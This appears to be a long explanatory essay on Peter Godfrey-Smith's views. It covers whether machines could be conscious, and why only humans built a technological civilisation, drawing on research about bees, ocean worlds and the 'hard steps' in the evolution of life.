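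He thinks people are very unlikely to copy their minds into large numbers of such machines, but says he shouldn't be confident about that. He is fairly confident only that discussions of uploading ignore a lot of brain activity that probably matters to experience. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) calls his view "fine-grained functionalism", meaning that a brain's material matters in practice because important details of what the brain does depend on it.

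His position is therefore weaker than it can sound. The introduction to his 2026 IAI News essay, *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, suggested that perhaps only living brains can be conscious. In the essay, he says that a suitable machine might not be fully alive. He also doesn't accept what Saad (2024) calls the biological requirement in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, which is that nothing in our world can have experiences without having biological states. Saad thinks this claim matters most to whether AI could be conscious. Even a perfect match between a brain state and an experience in humans would not establish it, because the experience might be produced by what the brain state does, and a machine might do that too.

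### Does it matter that AI has become more capable?

Godfrey-Smith doesn't discuss language models in the episode. In October 2023 he said that they lack both features in his theory: brain-like rhythms and the kind of point of view that an animal gets from sensing and acting. In March 2026 he called them "disturbingly impressive" candidates for artificial minds. He considered that they may not really be intelligent, but mostly explored the idea that a computer could be intelligent and feel nothing.

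AI systems have become far more capable since the interview, but this does little to weaken his main argument, because a better program can solve harder problems without changing the physical rhythms of the machine that runs it. Progress matters more to the other part of his theory, which concerns having a point of view. As robots come closer to having one, the question that remains is mostly about their hardware.

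Progress also makes it harder to say that computers lack feeling because they lack some ability. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, reads Godfrey-Smith as holding that ordinary computers can't achieve some broad ability or organisation that consciousness needs. If that is right and frogs are conscious, computers should never be able to match even a frog. Schwitzgebel thinks the trend suggests that computers might.

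The 2026 essay doesn't fit this reading well, because in it Godfrey-Smith suggests that having a nervous system may make only a fine-grained difference to thinking but a big difference to feeling. This makes his view compatible with very intelligent computers. But if a machine could learn, plan and cooperate as well as we do without feeling anything, it is unclear what feeling contributes. He could reply that feeling is essential to how animals do these things, even if machines do them differently, just as flapping is essential to how birds fly even though aeroplanes fly without it.

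### Other biological views

Godfrey-Smith's view is a form of biological naturalism, the idea that biological details of nervous systems or living bodies affect whether a system is conscious. Seth, a neuroscientist, goes further and proposes that only living systems are conscious, though he doesn't think life has to be carbon-based. Living things constantly rebuild themselves and maintain a boundary with their surroundings, and Seth thinks consciousness may depend on these processes.

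Schwitzgebel doubts that this would exclude machines. He imagines a solar-powered robot that finds energy, replaces its own faulty parts and repairs its shell. It wouldn't rebuild itself chemically as a cell does, but he thinks it would meet a minimal definition of a self-maintaining system. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* also objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Neither objection weakens Godfrey-Smith's position much, because he already allows that something non-living could have the right properties.

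Block thinks consciousness may depend on the processes that carry out a brain's computations, according to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a summary of his recent work. Different processes can carry out the same computation. For example, an AND gate gives an output only when both of its inputs are on, and you can build one from electrical circuits or water pipes. In a 2026 interview on Mindscape, Block says machines might make information available for reasoning and decisions without having any experience.

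One process Block has suggested is the way nervous systems keep switching between electrical and chemical signals. Godfrey-Smith thinks they may do this for a practical reason, because a brain that used only broadcast chemicals would be slow, and one that used only electrical connections would be hard to rewire as it learned. He doesn't see how the switching would help explain experience, though he thinks the rhythms could.

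Schwitzgebel has a more general argument against tying consciousness to our biology. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so other intelligent life has probably evolved somewhere, and it is unlikely to have brains just like ours. It would be suspicious if we were the only ones who felt anything. This is a good argument against requiring human neurons, but Godfrey-Smith doesn't require them. It would trouble him if some of these beings planned and cooperated as well as we do without anything like brain rhythms. Schwitzgebel accepts that this doesn't show that silicon chips can be conscious, since all conscious life might share some feature that chips lack.

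### Checking a machine for signs of consciousness

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues propose a way to assess whether AI systems are conscious without first settling which theory of consciousness is right. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), they derive indicators from neuroscientific theories and use them to adjust estimates of how likely a system is to be conscious. One indicator comes from the theory that consciousness involves a global workspace, which makes information available to many parts of a system at once.

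If Godfrey-Smith is right, an ordinary computer could have many of these indicators and still feel nothing. Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance that ordinary hardware rules out consciousness. Then you shouldn't put the chance that a program running on it is conscious above 40 percent, however many indicators it has, unless they also give you a reason to doubt the claim about hardware. You could add physical rhythms to the list, but you would have to look for them in the machine, not the program.

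It is also unclear how much each indicator should count. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* points out that nobody has calibrated the indicators for artificial systems. To do so, researchers would need some machines they knew were conscious and others they knew were not.

### Would a barrier be a bad thing?

If a machine can be intelligent without feeling anything, an upload might talk like you and comfort your family without giving you any more life. But Godfrey-Smith tells Rodriguez that a barrier between intelligence and feeling might not be a bad thing. If people built many sentient machines, those machines would be under human control, and he doubts their experiences would be good, at least early on. He expects the first attempts to be "klutzy" and "messed-up". He applies the reincarnation test he uses for farm animals and says he wouldn't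 want to come back as one of those machines.

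## Why did only humans build a technological civilisation?

*Living on Earth* treats minds as causes, and humans have changed the planet with their minds more than any other species has. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Godfrey-Smith gives more weight to culture than to intelligence in explaining this. He uses "culture" to mean picking up behaviour, skills and ideas from a community by watching, imitation and teaching. He thinks technological civilisation also required the right kind of body, a life on land and, much earlier, an unlikely event in the evolution of photosynthesis.

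### Knowing how to live somewhere

He takes the argument about culture mostly from the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who wrote *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Henrich argues that human communities eventually knew so much about living in their surroundings that nobody could have worked it all out alone in one lifetime. He compares this to Caesar crossing the Rubicon, because there was no turning back.

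Part of the evidence comes from European expeditions into places where Indigenous people already lived, especially in Australia. The Europeans were clever and had plenty of equipment and support. But they didn't know what they could eat or how to respond to the seasons, and many who got no help from local people died or turned back.

In the online notes to *Living on Earth*, Godfrey-Smith also quotes Henrich on how people in Tierra del Fuego made arrows. The work took 14 steps, seven tools and six materials. The makers chose the gnarled wood of an evergreen shrub, heated it and straightened it with their teeth. A right-handed archer had to use feathers from a bird's left wing. It is hard to tell which of these details matter, so a beginner is probably wise to copy them all.

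The expeditions show that intelligence isn't enough without local knowledge, but because they compare people with other people, they don't show that intelligence is unimportant. A chimpanzee that grew up in Tierra del Fuego would not have learned to make the arrow. Humans may be able to build up knowledge in this way because of our brainpower or, as the philosopher Kim Sterelny suggests, because we cooperate more.

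Godfrey-Smith says the contrast with octopuses helped him most. Octopuses have large brains and complex behaviour, but a young octopus drifts off as a larva and never spends time with its parents, so it can rely only on its genes and its own short experience. Many primates, dolphins and some birds learn from one another, and he thinks some animals might go further towards culture if humans left them more room.

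### What bees can learn from each other

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, tested whether an insect could learn from others something it could not discover for itself. They built a box with sugar solution under a clear lid. A bee could turn the lid by pushing a red tab, but first it had to push away a blue tab that blocked the red one, without a reward for that step.

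Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, but no bee opened a box. The researchers could train some bees only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. They then paired 15 untrained bees with these demonstrators. Five of the 15 learned to open the box within about 13 hours of foraging together, without ever getting a reward for the first step.

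Many researchers had thought that only humans could do this, but the learning may have been quite simple. All five successful bees had a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, while none of the five bees whose demonstrator pushed the tabs separately succeeded. A bee that followed close behind a squeezing demonstrator would make much the same movements and then find food. *Bumblebee social learning outcomes correlate with their flower-facing behaviour* argues that basic associative learning can also explain the results of many other experiments.

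The bees support Godfrey-Smith's point about octopuses. Bumblebee colonies in temperate regions usually last for only one generation, and the young queens that survive may have had little chance to learn from experienced workers, so any skills the colony had learned would mostly disappear. The demonstrator bees in the experiment also learned the trick from people rather than inventing it. An animal can be good at learning from others without building up a culture.

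### Hands, claws and fins

Dolphins live long, social lives and can learn by imitation, so Godfrey-Smith looks to their bodies to explain why they have no technology. He borrows Michael Trestman's idea of a "complex active body". An animal with such a body can move a lot, handle things and direct its behaviour at them, and it has good senses, including eyes that form images. Only three groups include animals like this: vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and crabs, and a few molluscs, mainly octopuses.

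Godfrey-Smith then looks for three further features:

- **Manipulation:** the animal can turn raw materials into new objects.
- **Open-ended behaviour:** it can do things that other members of its species have not done.
- **Centralised control:** it has a centralised nervous system, which can support a certain kind of intelligence if the brain becomes large.

| Animals | What they have | What they lack, on his account |
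|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | Manipulation and open-ended behaviour | Centralised control, and contact between generations |
| Fish | Centralised control | Much scope for manipulation |
| Arthropods | Many ways to manipulate things | Open-ended behaviour |
| Dolphins | Intelligence, social lives and learning by imitation | A body that can do much manipulation |
| Land mammals and birds | All three features | None of the three |

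He compares an arthropod's body to a Swiss army knife, which has many tools, each with a fixed purpose. This seems a little too strict for bees. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (Alem and colleagues, 2016), which his notes cite, describes bumblebees that learned to pull strings, something bees don't normally do in the wild. But pulling a string or pushing a tab is very different from making an arrow, so he may still be right about what arthropod limbs can do.

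### From sea to land

Animals in water can drift with the current or stay in one place and filter food, and they don't risk drying out. Moving around on land takes much more effort, but land animals can do things that are difficult underwater. Rodriguez recalls the book's point that hammering is hard in water. Land animals can also make fires, which can eventually get hot enough to smelt metals and mix alloys.

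Godfrey-Smith thinks it would be natural for animals on other planets to begin in the sea too. If so, any aliens with advanced technology would probably live on land and have bodies that still showed signs of a marine ancestor. Neil Shubin's book *Your Inner Fish* describes such signs in humans.

Some sea animals build things. In his notes to the third chapter, Godfrey-Smith describes a shrimp that seems to chisel its home out of rock with a claw, and octopuses that carry half coconut shells and assemble them for protection. One tiny crustacean makes rods largely from its own droppings and appears to farm algae on them. But he says that few sea animals use tools, and that chimpanzees, bonobos and crows are the most skilled tool users.

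Land may also have favoured better planning. The neuroscientist and engineer Malcolm MacIver argues that planning became more useful when vertebrates left the water, because they could see much further. Godfrey-Smith thinks MacIver may have a point, but notes that all the planning animals he discusses are warm-blooded. Warm blood supports a more powerful brain and is easier to maintain on land. Dolphins' ancestors were land mammals, so dolphins don't show that a powerful brain can evolve in the sea.

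### Technology on ocean worlds

Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, ask how surprising it is that we live on land. They estimate that our galaxy has about 10,000 ocean worlds for every world with both land and sea. Most of those oceans lie under ice. The chance that a randomly chosen technological species lives on land is then:

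P(land | technology) = ξ(1 − e^(−λt_L)) / [ξ(1 − e^(−λt_L)) + (1 − e^(−λt_O))]

Here ξ is the number of land worlds per ocean world, which is 1/10,000. The rate at which technology arises is λ, which they first assume is the same on both kinds of world. A land world stays suitable for a time t_L of 10 billion years, and an ocean world for a time t_O of 1 billion years. The expression 1 − e^(−λt) is the chance that technology arises at least once in time t.

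If technology is very rare, the odds depend on the total time available. One land world provides 10 billion years, while 10,000 ocean worlds provide 10,000 billion years in total, so about one technological species in 1,000 would live on land. If technology almost always arises, the extra time on land makes no difference, and only about one in 10,000 would live there.

Either we are a fluke, or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Lingam and colleagues give three ways to make our position unsurprising:

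- Technology could arise at least 1,000 times more slowly in oceans.
- Oceans could stay suitable for less than about a million years, which they find hard to believe.
- The share of ocean worlds that are suitable at all could be 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the share of land worlds.

Godfrey-Smith's argument supports the first of these. Lingam and colleagues add that water is about 800 times denser than air, so moving through it takes far more energy. They also discuss the lack of fire, but hot volcanic vents might provide a substitute.

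The calculation can strongly support the idea that oceans are bad for technology. Suppose you give that idea only a 1 percent chance, and think that if it is wrong, one technological species in 1,000 lives on land. Learning that your own species lives on land should then raise the 1 percent to about 91 percent. But this treats humans as a random sample of all technological species, and Lingam and colleagues accept that such reasoning has problems.

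It also doesn't show why oceans are bad for technology. Most of the oceans in the estimate are sealed under ice, and many may lack the oxygen or nutrients that large animals need. That could explain why we live on land even if hammering underwater were easy.

### Would evolution go the same way again?

Godfrey-Smith's prediction about aliens assumes that evolution would take a similar course elsewhere. Stephen Jay Gould denied this in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the history of life to around the Cambrian period, about 540 million years ago, and replaying it under slightly different circumstances. He saw no reason to expect the result to look much like life today.

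The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagreed, partly because different groups of animals have often evolved the same solutions independently. In *Meeting the Aliens* (2024), a summary of an earlier lecture, he argues that intelligence is as inevitable as camera eyes. He admits that, if so, it is strange that we have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere.

Godfrey-Smith found Gould persuasive at first, but while working on *Living on Earth* he moved towards Conway Morris's view, although he hasn't read Conway Morris's book on the subject. He now expects that if evolution ran again from the Cambrian, it would produce animals somewhat similar to ours and another move from sea to land. He thinks the much earlier evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis was far less certain to happen.

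### Making use of water

Photosynthesis uses light to build living material, and it needs a supply of electrons. Some bacteria get them from substances such as hydrogen sulphide, which are plentiful only in certain places. Water is far more common, but its electrons are hard to remove.

The ancestors of today's cyanobacteria managed this by combining two machines, each of which had carried out a form of photosynthesis on its own. One removes electrons from water, leaving oxygen as waste. The other uses light to give the electrons more energy, so that the cell can build sugars. To use water this way, a cell needed both machines, a connection between them and a way to split water.

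Godfrey-Smith says that Andrew Knoll, who studies early life at Harvard, thinks this was very hard to evolve. Without it, many planets might have only a little life, in odd places where the raw materials happened to exist. Once cells could use water, life could spread much more widely, and more life meant more evolution and more new kinds of organism. The oxygen later made animals possible, but Godfrey-Smith told Nautilus that filling the air with it did not benefit the cyanobacteria.

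When Godfrey-Smith explained this to the insect biologist Andrew Barron, Barron called it "oxygenist". He thought it was chauvinistic to assume that only one chemical process could fill a planet with life. He didn't suggest a particular alternative, but thought nature was probably more inventive than we can imagine.

Barron's objection is more convincing for life than for technology. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an open fire needs about 88 percent of today's oxygen level. A planet could therefore be full of life but have too little oxygen for the fires needed to smelt metal.

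### Was it really so unlikely?

Knoll's view fits the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 argument about the timing of our evolution. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. Carter thought that if intelligent life usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared earlier. If it usually takes much longer than a star lasts, most planets never get it, and the few that do tend to get it late. He concluded that our evolution must have included at least one hard step. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one that was unlikely to happen in the time available. Popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans.

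Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen reached roughly its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. People need more than half of that level to live somewhere permanently, so we could not have lived on Earth during the first 91 percent of its history. We might have arrived late because oxygen rose late, even if each step was likely once conditions were right.

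Mills and colleagues also argue that something can happen only once without being unlikely. The first organisms to produce oxygen may have competed so well that no others had time to evolve the same ability, or others may have evolved it and then died out. They give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. The ancestors of plants had done something similar more than a billion years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, and if these had died out long ago, we would probably think that only the ancestors of plants had taken in a bacterium this way.

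This weakens the case for a lucky event, but Knoll also points to the difficulty of combining the two machines, a reason that doesn't depend on how often it happened. A shortage of oxygen can't explain why the first oxygen producers took so long to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that the sea may have been too hot for them, or that there may have been too little land and fresh water. They don't claim to have disproved Carter's model.

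Mills and colleagues' discussion of humans raises a difficulty for Godfrey-Smith's view of what happened after the Cambrian. Mammals and birds had the right kind of body and plenty of oxygen for many millions of years before humans appeared, yet as far as we know, none of them built a civilisation. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have prevented other species from building one by taking over the niche, and perhaps by driving the Neanderthals to extinction, but this can't explain why no civilisation arose before humans existed. A replay of evolution might therefore produce clever land animals but no technology.

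### What one planet can tell us

Some evolutionary changes have happened repeatedly on Earth. Image-forming eyes may have evolved about 40 times, and arthropods and vertebrates moved onto land separately. This gives us some reason to expect similar changes on similar planets, although all these animals shared a common ancestor and the same oxygen-rich world.

We have much less to go on with oxygen-producing photosynthesis and technology, because we know of only one surviving origin for each. Suppose that oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolves on only one in a million planets with life, and that technology depends on it. Any species able to wonder about this would still find that such photosynthesis had evolved on its own planet, just as it would if every planet with life had it. So we can't tell from its evolution on Earth whether it is rare or common.

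If technological civilisation is very rare, that could explain why Conway Morris's aliens are missing, even if he is right about how animals evolve. But Mills and colleagues say that most people who search for alien technology aren't puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky.
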